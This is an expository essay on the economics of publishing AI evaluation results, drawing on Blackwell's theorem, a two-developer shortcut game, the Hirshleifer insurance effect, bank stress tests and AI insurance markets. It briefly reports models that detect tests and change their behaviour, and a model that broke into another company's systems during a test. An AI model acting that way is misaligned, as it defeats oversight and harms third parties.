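# When publishing AI evaluation results can make everyone worse off

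## What evaluation results are, and why more information should help

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system, usually a set of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run evaluations while they build a model and before they release it, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own. Much of what they find becomes public. The main argument for publishing it is that people who know more choose better. This is true for one person deciding alone, but it can fail for a group, because each member also reacts to what the others have learned. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1971 that public news can lower welfare, for instance by arriving before people have insured each other against it, and later theorists have found several other ways this can happen.

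A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as how long a software task it can finish. A risk evaluation tests whether the system could cause serious harm, through misuse or on its own. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides risk evaluations into tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to build a weapon, and tests of "alignment", meaning how prone the system is to use such capabilities for harm. Capability and risk evaluations overlap a good deal in practice. For example, a test of skill at finding software flaws can be both, because that skill is useful to security firms and criminals alike.

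Shevlane and colleagues expected evaluation results to come from the developer's own staff, from outside researchers with access to the model, and from independent auditors, who were scarce in 2023. Government bodies in Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union now also share guidance on testing through an international network. Results appear on leaderboards (public rankings of models), in research papers, on company blogs and in model cards, which developers publish to describe their models. Developers of the most advanced systems mostly call theirs system cards. Laws in some places now require these developers to publish certain safety information.

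An evaluation result is best thought of as a noisy signal, because most results come from a single source and even an accurately reported score may predict little. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 public results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests run on many models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported anything. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that current techniques often fail to anticipate how systems perform in real use, according to the summary in OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*,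 adds that some models can tell a test from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

People use an evaluation result for different purposes. Users compare products, investors revise their estimates of a company's worth, and rival developers learn how far ahead or behind they are. Attackers can find out which model would help them most, defenders can find out what to prepare for, and officials decide whether to step in. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance note from Canada's industry ministry, recommends being as transparent as possible by default, with more detail for trusted bodies and the developer than for the public. Its exceptions cover dangerous test questions, methods of attack, and test sets that could leak into training data. These all concern how a test works and don't address whether the headline result could itself do damage, which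 a theorem seems to rule out.

### Why one decision-maker cannot lose

The theorem, by the statistician David Blackwell, compares two sources of information. One source is a "garbling" of another if a person could produce it by randomly scrambling the other's results, without looking at the facts again. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell showed that a garbled source is never more useful than the original. He also proved the converse, that a source that is never more useful than another must be a garbling of it, but only for questions with two possible answers. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he gave a new proof of the general equivalence and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

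In symbols, let θ be the unknown fact, for instance whether a model is safe or dangerous, and let s be the result of a test. Write each test as a table of probabilities with one row for each possible θ and one column for each possible s. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines test P as a garbling of test Q when

P = QM

for some table M whose entries are not negative and whose rows each sum to one. M is the scrambling. If u(a, θ) is the payoff from action a when the fact is θ, the value of a test to the decision-maker is

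V = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | s) ] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)],

where E means the expected value. The first term is what she can expect if she sees the result and then picks the best action. The second is the best she can do blind. Blackwell's theorem is that P = QM for some M exactly when V(Q) ≥ V(P) for every set of actions, every payoff function and every prior belief about θ.

Half of the proof is that whoever holds the better test can scramble its results and then act as the holder of the worse test would. She therefore has every strategy the other person has, and perhaps more. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists having this larger set of strategies as a third condition equivalent to the other two. A blank test, which gives the same result regardless of the facts, is a garbling of every test. Its value is zero, so no free test can have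 a value below zero.

Suppose a developer has a model that is dangerous with probability 0.2. Deploying it yields +10 if it is safe and −50 if it is dangerous. Holding it back yields 0. Without a test, deploying has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the developer holds the model back.

The developer now gets a test that is right 90% of the time for both safe and dangerous models. The model is safe and passes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and it is dangerous and passes with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the developer deploys only after a pass, the expected payoff is 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 6.2. A perfect test would yield 8, since the developer would deploy every safe model and no dangerous one. For a test with accuracy q of at least one half, the expected payoff is 18q − 10 or zero, whichever is larger.

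| Information | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| No test | 0 |
| Test right 55% of the time | 0 |
| Test right 80% of the time | 4.4 |
| Test right 90% of the time | 6.2 |
| Perfect test | 8 |

The 80% test is a garbling of the 90% test, because flipping the 90% test's result one time in eight gives a result that is right exactly 80% of the time. The 55% test carries some information but too little to change the decision, because the risk is too high to deploy even after a pass. More accuracy either raises the payoff or leaves it unchanged.

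Many pairs of tests can't be ranked this way. One test might catch every dangerous model but fail 30% of safe ones, while another passes every safe model but misses 10% of dangerous ones. In the example, the second test is better, with a payoff of 7 against 5.6. If the loss from a dangerous deployment rises from 50 to 500, the second test becomes worthless, while the first still yields 5.6. Neither test is a garbling of the other, and which counts as more informative depends on the stakes.

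The theorem's conditions are easy to meet in a private decision but hard to meet when results are public. There is one decision-maker, and she can ignore the signal, so her payoff cannot drop below what she had without it. Nobody else's behaviour changes, so the +10, the −50 and the 0 stay the same whether or not the test exists. She also has to know how reliable the test is. If a developer believed the test was 90% accurate when it was really a coin toss, she would deploy after every pass, and her expected payoff would be −1, which is worse than having no test. Given the state of the public record, knowing the test's reliability is already a demanding condition, but better reporting could correct one person's mistake about it. If other people's behaviour does change, however, the result can do harm even when every reader understands it perfectly.

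### A game in which publication hurts both players

Two developers are building competing systems. Each can work carefully, take shortcut 1 or take shortcut 2. Only one shortcut works, and at the start each is equally likely to be the one that does. If both developers work carefully, each gets 3. If one takes the working shortcut while the other works carefully, the first gets 4 and the second gets 0. If both take the working shortcut, they compete away most of the gain and get 1 each. A developer who takes the wrong shortcut loses 10 whatever the rival does, and the rival gets the same as if that developer had worked carefully.

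As long as nobody knows which shortcut works, a developer who takes one can expect at most 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3. Careful work is better whatever the rival does, so both developers work carefully and each gets 3.

Then someone publishes an evaluation that reveals which shortcut works. Developers rule out the wrong one and face the choice below, where the first payoff in each pair goes to the developer choosing the row.

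| | Rival works carefully | Rival takes the working shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Work carefully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Take the working shortcut** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A developer who takes the shortcut gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival works carefully, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival takes the shortcut too. Both therefore take it and end up with 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard game where each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Their ignorance had kept the developers cooperating. A developer who ignored the news and kept working carefully would do even worse, getting 0 while its rival took the shortcut.

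In this game, making the published result more accurate can leave both developers worse off. Suppose the result points to the right shortcut with probability q. As long as q is below 13/14, or about 93%, the risk of losing 10 deters both developers from following it, and each keeps the 3. Above that point both follow the result, and each can expect 11q − 10. A 90% accurate result therefore does no harm, but a 95% accurate one cuts each developer's expected payoff to 0.45, and even a perfect one brings it back up only to 1. For the lone developer deciding whether to deploy, greater accuracy at worst made no difference.

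Withholding the result protects the two developers only if neither can run the same test in private. A developer that can run it has a reason to do so whether or not its rival knows the result. Being the only one who knows raises its payoff from 3 to 4, and finding out when the rival already knows raises it from 0 to 1.

The game proves that publication can cause harm, but not how common that harm is. The result depends heavily on the payoff when both developers use working shortcuts. If each received a payoff of 3.5 instead of 1, they would respond to publication in the same way, but both would gain from it. Publication is harmful in this game because each developer's shortcut takes more from the rival than it adds for the developer who uses it.

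### What earlier theory found

The economists Eliaz and Serrano (2010) study a game like this one in *Sending Information to Interactive Receivers Playing a Generalized Prisoners' Dilemma*. A planner knows which action is the tempting one and must decide whom to tell. Their opening example has three possible states, each with a different tempting action. Two uninformed players can settle on one action and get 4/3 each on average. If both knew the state, both would take the tempting action and get 0. The planner does best by giving information to only one player, which raises the players' combined payoff from 8/3 to 3. So there are options besides full publication and full secrecy, though the gain in this case comes from treating two identical players unequally.

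In a simpler case, one player guesses the colour of a playing card aloud and then a second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets 2 dollars; otherwise whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the opposite colour and each expects 3 dollars. When both have seen it, they both name the true colour and each get 2. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) takes this example from Bassan and colleagues. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) includes a game between two teams in which perfect information hurts every participant.

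Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris offered a general explanation in 2016, which *Relational Communication* (2019) summarises. When a player has more information, an outcome must satisfy more conditions before she will go along with it. In the two-shortcut game, an uninformed developer works carefully if that is best on average over both possibilities. An informed developer has to prefer careful work in each possibility separately, and she doesn't prefer it in either.

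Whether information helps a player also depends on who else knows the player has it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses a textbook case of two firms that make the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm moves first and the other sees its choice, the leader makes 6 units, the follower's best reply is 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The follower earns 7 less than before because the leader knows that the follower will see its output and can't credibly ignore it. If the follower had seen the leader's output in secret, the leader would still have made 4 units and the follower would still have earned 16.

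*The positive value of information* (Neyman, 1991) generalises this point by showing that, in a properly modelled game, a player cannot end up worse off when their information improves and everyone else's stays the same. The usual examples of harm compare games in which the other players' knowledge differs too. A published evaluation informs each reader and also lets each reader know that the others are informed, and the second effect is the one that can do harm. It can even harm a bystander. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025), Ann wants to match both the facts and her neighbour Bob, while Bob also wants to match Carol. Public information harms Ann only if she is worse off when Bob and Carol each know what their neighbour knows.

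Other results identify games without this danger. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so more information cannot make both sides worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that it also cannot hurt the player who receives it. Bassan and colleagues, in *Positive value of information in games*, show that everybody gains from more information in games with a single outcome that is the best available for every player. The two-shortcut game is outside that class because each developer does best when its rival gets nothing.

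Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in practically every game, some small change would leave a player with less information and a higher payoff. The theorem gives no reason to think that harm from publication is everywhere, because they measure information with a single number, and a change can lower that number while making the signal more informative about what matters. They acknowledge that on such a measure, even a lone decision-maker can appear to be worse off with more information.

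### What "worse off" means

The claim that publication causes harm can mean three different things, which need different evidence. All three concern ex ante welfare, Wᵢ, which is how well off person i expects to be before anyone knows the result. The first is that everyone is worse off, meaning that publication lowers Wᵢ for every i. The second is that total welfare is lower, meaning that publication lowers the sum of the Wᵢ, which can happen while some people gain. The third is that some people lose, meaning that publication lowers Wᵢ for at least one person, which can happen even if the total rises.

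The timing of the judgment matters because useful information sometimes leads to a worse outcome. In the deploy-or-hold example, a dangerous model passes the 90% test in 2% of cases, and the developer then loses 50 that it would have kept with no test. The test is still worth 6.2 when judged in advance. Likewise, a fall in a company's share price after a poor result does not by itself show that a policy of publishing results made the company worse off in expectation.

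| What people learn | Payoffs before | Payoffs after | What falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both developers learn which shortcut works | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | Everyone's welfare |
| Only one developer learns it | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | Total welfare and one person's |
| One firm sees the other's output | 16, 16 | 18, 9 | Total profit and one firm's |
| The same, counting buyers | 16, 16, 32 | 18, 9, 40.5 | One firm's profit only |

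The last two rows describe the same event. Once the follower can see the leader's output, the firms together make 9 units instead of 8 and the price drops from 4 to 3, so buyers gain more than the firms lose. The total falls if it includes only the firms but rises if it also includes buyers. Similarly, "everyone" in the two-shortcut game covers only the two developers, and their customers might lose from careless work or gain from getting a product sooner.

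A laboratory experiment shows how easily a loss for all the players can be mistaken for a loss for everyone. In *When Curiosity Kills the Profits* (Jamison and Karlan, 2008), people at Berkeley bid in pairs for imaginary works of art, and the higher bidder paid their own bid. In some pairs, both bidders could see what the object was worth to each of them, while in others each bidder knew only their own valuation. Average profits were 5.91 with the public information and 8.04 without it. The paper reports that about half the participants had preferred the public version when asked beforehand, though its own table puts the number at 72 of 105. People's preference for public information is therefore poor evidence that they profit from it. The gap in profits is partly due to the design, because bidders weren't told even the range their valuations were drawn from. If they had known the range and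 the valuations had been independent, standard theory would predict no difference. Bidders with public information earned less because they bid more, and in a real auction that extra money would have gone to the seller.

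## How early news of a loss destroys insurance against it

The developers in the two-shortcut game lost because each took advantage of the other. Publication can also do harm when nobody takes advantage of anyone. Insurance works because people agree to share a loss before they know who will suffer it. If they find out first, those who are safe have no reason to share the loss, so the others can no longer get insurance. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

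### Why a community might pay nothing for news

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge means knowing early about something that everyone will see in time, such as next year's weather. Discovery means finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as whether an alloy with an extremely high melting point is possible. An AI evaluation that finds a flaw in a model provides foreknowledge if attackers would eventually have found the flaw anyway, and discovery if nobody would have found it without the test.

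Hirshleifer's main example, which is about foreknowledge, is a community where corn is the only good and everyone has 100 units now. Next year each person will have 200 units if the harvest is good, which has a probability of 0.6, and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims that pay out only after a good harvest or only after a bad one. They are all alike, so no trade takes place, but there are prices at which everyone is content to keep what they have. At those prices, a claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn if it pays out after a good harvest and 0.5 if it pays out after a bad one.

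Suppose one person learns in secret that the harvest will be good. Her claim to 80 units after a bad harvest is now worthless, but nobody else knows that, so she can exchange it at the old prices for another 133.3 units after a good one. Hirshleifer measures well-being on a logarithmic scale, where each extra unit matters less than the one before. The prospect of secret news, whether good or bad, raises her expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. She can raise it to 10.88 by staking everything she owns on the news and then publishing it so that prices move in her favour, but both gains come entirely from the people she trades with.

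If everyone learns the news together, the price of a good-harvest claim jumps to 0.5 and the price of a bad-harvest claim drops to zero. Nobody can find a trading partner who hasn't heard, so everyone ends up with the corn they would have had anyway, and expected utility stays at 9.54. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay an outsider nothing for such news.

Individuals still have good reason to spend real resources on being first to know, even though that spending is a waste for the community. Differences of opinion add to the waste. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, a horse race costs $100 to run and produces knowledge worth $5. Each owner is convinced that their horse is the fastest and expects to make $90 by betting on it. No owner would pay for the race alone, but two would split the cost.

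When people start out with different claims, public news can harm them. Someone who owns mostly good-harvest claims gains if the news is good and loses if it is bad. She could have reduced that risk by trading some of her claims away before the news, but afterwards it is too late. Hirshleifer concluded that cautious people in this position would pay the outsider to keep quiet until they had traded, after which the news would neither help nor harm them.

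So far, people could only trade on the news. Hirshleifer then lets each person give up one unit of corn now to add 2.5 units to either the good harvest or the bad one. Public news now has some value, because everyone can invest for the harvest that is coming. The reward for private knowledge is still far larger: if the harvest will be good, each person gets 2.5 extra units when the news is public, but someone who alone knows it gets 137.5.

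### Two firms and one exploitable model

Two firms depend on different AI models. Exactly one model will prove exploitable, and each is equally likely to be that one. The firm using it will end up with 0, and the other firm will have 100. Each firm values wealth w at √w, a common way to represent dislike of risk.

If neither firm knows which model is the bad one, they can agree to split whatever is left. Each then has 50 for certain, with a utility of √50, or 7.07. Now suppose a tester publishes the answer before they sign. The safe firm won't sign, and seen from before the announcement, each firm's expected utility is

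½√100 + ½√0 = 5.

Average wealth is 50 in both cases, but publication makes each firm's wealth uncertain. A firm would get the same utility of 5 from a sure 25, so each would give up half of its 50 to delay the announcement until after they had signed. Publication lowers both firms' ex ante welfare, so it makes everyone in this example worse off.

A less accurate result does less harm. If it points to the right model with probability q, the firm it points to can still buy insurance, but on worse terms. At fair prices that firm ends up with 100(1 − q) for certain and the other with 100q, so each firm's expected utility before publication is 5(√q + √(1 − q)). This is 7.04 when the result is 60% accurate, 6.32 at 90% and 5 at 100%. The harm starts as soon as accuracy exceeds 50% and grows slowly at first, whereas in the two-shortcut game publication did no harm until accuracy passed a threshold.

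Early warning can also prevent losses. Suppose a firm that learns in time that its model is exploitable can save an amount g. If publication comes before the firms sign, the affected firm has g and the other has 100, so expected utility is (10 + √g)/2. This is better than silence only if g exceeds about 17. If publication comes after they sign, the affected firm still saves g, but the firms share the total and each has (100 + g)/2.

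| Amount saved by the warning (g) | No publication | Published before signing | Published after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 5.00 | 7.07 |
| 10 | 7.07 | 6.58 | 7.42 |
| 17.2 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.65 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 8.54 | 8.66 |
| 100 | 7.07 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Whenever the warning can save something but not everything, the best policy is to publish after signing. A debate about whether to publish can easily miss this, because whether a result does harm or good depends on when it is published. The timing matters most when g is small. If g is 10, publishing before signing is worse than not publishing at all, but publishing after signing is better.

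Late publication has two practical weaknesses. First, a firm that must share the savings has less reason to make them. If the affected firm must spend 6 to save 10 but keeps only 5 of the savings, it will do nothing unless the contract requires it to act. Insurers call this moral hazard. Second, business insurance usually comes up for renewal every year, so a result published after one contract is signed will still be known before the next one is. A firm whose model turns out to be exploitable in March may be covered until December and then find that no insurer will renew its cover.

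### What bank stress tests add

The closest case that economists have studied in detail is the bank stress test, in which a regulator estimates how much capital each bank would have left after a severe shock. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) describes the 2013 American test, which covered 18 large banking groups. In the test's scenario, unemployment rose to 12% and share prices fell by more than half. The Federal Reserve published each bank's results, although it keeps its ordinary examinations confidential.

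Banks insure each other against sudden withdrawals, for instance by holding deposits with one another. Goldstein and Sapra point out that this becomes harder once everybody knows which banks are weak. But withholding this information can also stop banks from sharing risk, because if the whole sector looks weak, nobody wants to insure any bank without knowing more about it.

*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) models both dangers. A bank's assets are worth θ + ε, where θ is the part the regulator can measure and ε is later luck that averages zero. A bank that ends up with less than 1 in cash suffers an extra loss, perhaps because its depositors run. It can insure itself by selling its assets for a sure price equal to their expected value given what buyers know.

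If θ averages at least 1 across banks and the banks don't know their own θ, the regulator can do no better than to publish nothing. Every bank can then sell for at least 1 and be safe. Full disclosure does equally well only if no bank has a θ below 1, since it leaves any such weak bank without insurance. If θ averages less than 1, publishing nothing leaves every bank without insurance, and the regulator does best with two grades. It gives the top grade to all the strong banks, those with a θ of at least 1, and to just enough weak ones to bring the group's average down to exactly 1.

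For example, suppose that half the banks have a θ of 1.1 and half have a θ of 0.8, so the average is 0.95.

| What the regulator publishes | Banks that can insure themselves |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Every bank's θ | 50% |
| Two grades, if banks don't know their own θ | 75% |
| Two grades, if banks do know their own θ | 60% |

With two grades, the regulator can give half of the weak banks the same top grade as the strong ones, because a group with two strong banks for every weak one has an average value of 1. This doesn't deceive buyers, because the regulator announces the grading rule before seeing any results, and buyers pay what a bank with the top grade is worth on average.

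The last row is lower because a strong bank that knows its own θ won't sell assets worth 1.1 for 1 unless it values the insurance at 0.1 or more. If it values the insurance at 0.05, the top group has to average 1.05, so it can include only a fifth of the weak banks. Goldstein and Leitner find that such private knowledge generally calls for more disclosure, sometimes even when the average bank is sound. AI developers test their own systems and often know more than the public, so this version of the model fits them better.

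Studies of actual stress tests provide much less evidence about lost insurance. According to Goldstein and Leitner, they show that the results gave markets new information and moved prices, but the benefits and drawbacks are hard to work out because governments often acted at the same time. In 2009 the American government promised capital to any tested bank that couldn't raise it privately, which could have calmed markets whatever the results were. Goldstein and Sapra suggest that those tests succeeded largely because regulators said beforehand what they would require of banks that failed. They contrast this with Europe's 2010 tests, which many observers didn't find credible. Heitz and Wheeler, writing for the Boston Fed, consider it an open question whether publishing the results leads investors to do more or less research of their own.

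Theory and policy advice on disclosure also differ. In *The dark side of stress tests*, Goncharenko, Hledik and Pinto (2018) find in a model that disclosure lowers expected risk-adjusted profits for a considerable share of banks, though the public could still gain. When the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results in June 2020, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti warned in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that anything short of full transparency risked financial instability. Goldstein and Sapra also favour disclosure on balance, because they put the stability of the whole system ahead of harm to individual banks.

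### How much AI insurance there is to lose

Publishing an AI evaluation result can destroy insurance only if firms would otherwise have had it and insurers respond to news about particular models. Until recently, most firms had some cover by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary business policies covered AI losses because they did not exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most general liability policies in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them, the broadest of which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.

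Insurers have moved quickly to get permission to use such exclusions. More than 60 filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper also cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. A filing only gives an insurer the option of using an exclusion, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that many policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

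A small specialist market for AI insurance is growing at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, including 14 products or policy extensions written for AI. It relies on insurers' public claims, so it treats its count of covered threats as an upper bound. CSIS puts the limit for specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. The largest developers therefore have little insurance against their largest losses, whether or not evaluation results are published.

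Most insurers don't yet price on evaluation results. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". In a survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market in mid-2025, most answers reflected opinion more than data, and insurers often didn't know whether a customer used AI. An insurer that doesn't know whether a firm uses AI can't raise its premium when the firm's model does badly on a test. The new exclusions apply to all generative AI, so users of safe models lose cover along with users of unsafe ones.

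Published results may still have made insurers more nervous about AI in general, but the timing of one case is a reason to be careful about assuming so. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. According to CSIS, the Insurance Services Office had confirmed 11 days earlier that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. OpenAI's disclosure therefore can't have prompted the draft, though earlier disclosures might have.

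Some specialist insurance policies depend on test results. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold one since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for an AI system, and the policy pays out if the system misses the target. A test before signing shows how good the system is now, so the remaining risk to insure is that it gets worse, for instance because real-world data drifts away from the data it learned from. A customer whose system does badly on the test can no longer insure against a fault the system already has, which is the Hirshleifer effect on a small scale. But the test also allows the customer to insure against later faults, which nobody would cover without it.

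The two-firm example also assumes that one firm is safe whenever the other is hit, but many businesses rely on the same few AI models. If both firms used one model with an even chance of being exploitable, either both would end up with 100 or both would end up with nothing. They couldn't help each other, so their expected utility would be 5 with or without publication, and a warning that saved anything would be worth publishing. An outside insurer with enough capital could still cover them both, but this is the kind of risk insurers fear most. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers couldn't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues consider this kind of risk the one really new obstacle to insuring AI. A bad result for a widely used model therefore probably destroys less insurance than a bad result for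 one firm's own system.

How much an early warning could save depends on the type of loss. A firm that learns its model gives unreliable medical or legal answers can stop using it for those tasks, which might save well over 17% of what is at stake. Attacks on software leave less time. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reported that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). A firm that needs a week to install a fix would save little. Jim Williamson, the chief executive of the insurer Everest, thinks AI has changed the problem less, saying of cyber risk that "we are in the same arms race we were before AI", according to Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026).

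### Whether insurers need results before they will sell

The case for silence assumes that insurers will sell cover to firms they know little about, which Gallagher Re doubts. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. If such restrictions become normal and independent evaluators can't test the models, Gallagher Re expects insurers to charge more, cover less or both. Pocock, who wrote Gallagher Re's report, argues that insurers need to understand how models behave in practice. There is plenty of demand for cover, since 63% of executives in a 2026 survey cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* wanted to buy insurance against AI risks.

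The two-firm example shows when this reply succeeds. Suppose an outside insurer offers one firm full cover against losing its 100. The fair premium is 50, but the firm would pay up to 75, because a sure 25 is worth as much to it as going without insurance. If the insurer doesn't know the odds and asks for 80 to be safe, the firm refuses, and silence leaves it as badly off as early publication would. If someone publishes that half of such models prove exploitable, the insurer can lower its price towards 50. But if someone publishes which models are exploitable, the market closes. Publishing how often losses happen therefore makes insurance possible, but publishing who will suffer them destroys it. The regulator's two grades work similarly, because they show buyers what a group is worth without identifying its weak members.

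The case for not publishing results is also weaker when firms have private information. If both firms had already tested their own models in secret, the safe one would refuse to share losses, and the other could infer why. The insurance would collapse even if nothing were published. This is adverse selection, in which the customers most eager for cover are the ones most likely to claim. CSIS believes the insurance market works badly mainly because insurers don't know how customers use and control AI.

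Even so, the results that developers publish today may not be the ones insurers need. Gallagher Re objects that standard benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed sets of questions and were "not designed to predict real-world loss". On several of them, leading models score so close to the maximum that an insurer can't tell them apart, and none of the usual methods measures whether one failure would hit many customers at once. Gallagher Re has a commercial interest in a larger AI insurance market, but its criticism fits the weak public record on evaluations. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, which would supply the missing loss figures. It could report how often each kind of failure occurs without naming the firms most likely to suffer the next one.

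Cyber insurance shows that cover can grow without good test results. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s, and after about 20 years American firms were spending several billion dollars a year on them. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. The insurers never developed good ways to check how secure their customers were. A record of past losses, especially from the large data breaches of 2013 to 2017, helped them set prices. Insurers may therefore manage without evaluations of individual AI models, but firms could lack adequate cover for years while insurers wait for enough losses to learn from.

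Sending results to insurers confidentially would not avoid the Hirshleifer effect. An insurer that knows which model is exploitable will refuse to cover the firm using it, even if the public doesn't know. The firm keeps its protection only if the insurer commits before the result arrives. For example, they could sign a multi-year policy before testing that requires the firm to act on any warning.

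## Why people can give a public signal too much weight

Publication can do harm even when there is no insurance to lose and no rival to take advantage of. Everyone who reads a published result knows that others have read it too, so it helps them judge the facts and predict what other people will do. Anyone who gains from acting like others then has a reason to rely on the result more than its accuracy justifies. If they all do this, an error in the result skews all their decisions in the same direction.

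Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) gives the standard model of this problem. The model is a beauty contest, a game in which people try to match both the facts and each other's choices. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces most other readers pick.

### How the model works

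Suppose many firms are deciding how much of their work to hand over to a new AI model. The right amount, θ, depends on how good the model is, which nobody knows exactly. A published headline score gives every firm the same estimate of θ, the public signal y = θ + η, where η is the error. Each firm i also runs its own trials, which give it a private signal, xᵢ = θ + εᵢ, with its own error εᵢ. All the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error.

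Firm i chooses an action aᵢ, and its payoff is

uᵢ = −(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄).

Here Lᵢ is the average squared distance between the firm's action and everyone else's, L̄ is the average of Lᵢ across all firms, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much firms care about matching each other. Because L̄ is subtracted, a firm gains from matching others only if it is closer to them than the average firm is. These gains are offset by other firms' losses when the payoffs are added up, so welfare, W, is minus the average squared distance between the firms' actions and θ. It therefore depends only on how well firms' actions match the facts.

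A firm does best by choosing

aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ(θ) + rEᵢ(ā),

where ā is the average action and Eᵢ means firm i's expectation. Its best estimate of θ weights each signal by its precision, so Eᵢ(θ) = (αy + βxᵢ)/(α + β). To predict ā, suppose every other firm puts weight k on its private signal and 1 − k on the public one. Private errors cancel out across many firms, so ā = kθ + (1 − k)y. Substituting this into the best choice gives

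aᵢ = (1 − r + rk)Eᵢ(θ) + r(1 − k)y.

The firm's own weight on xᵢ is now (1 − r + rk)β/(α + β). In equilibrium all firms use the same weight, so this must equal k. Solving for k gives the equilibrium action:

aᵢ = [αy + β(1 − r)xᵢ] / [α + β(1 − r)].

This is the formula for the best estimate of θ, except that β has shrunk to β(1 − r). Firms treat their own trials as less precise than they are, and the more they care about matching, the greater the discount. The average squared error that results gives welfare:

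W = −[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]².

More precise private signals always raise W. A more precise public signal lowers W when r is above one half, meaning firms care more about matching each other than about being right, and β/α is greater than 1/[(2r − 1)(1 − r)], which requires their private signals to be already much more precise than the public one. If firms had no private signals, W would be −1/α, and a more precise public signal would always help.

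### A public signal that makes well-informed firms worse off

The table shows what happens as the public signal becomes more precise, with β = 20 and r = 0.75. The last column shows what welfare would be if firms gave the signal only the weight its accuracy justifies, α/(α + β).

| Public precision (α) | Weight firms give it | Weight its accuracy justifies | Welfare | Welfare with the justified weight |
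|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 2.5 | 33% | 11% | −0.067 | −0.044 |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | −0.050 | −0.033 |
| 20 | 80% | 50% | −0.034 | −0.025 |

Firms would make better decisions with a public signal of precision 2.5 if they gave it the right weight, which is a ninth. Instead they give it a third, and end up worse off than with no public signal. Its precision has to reach 10 before they do as well as they would without it.

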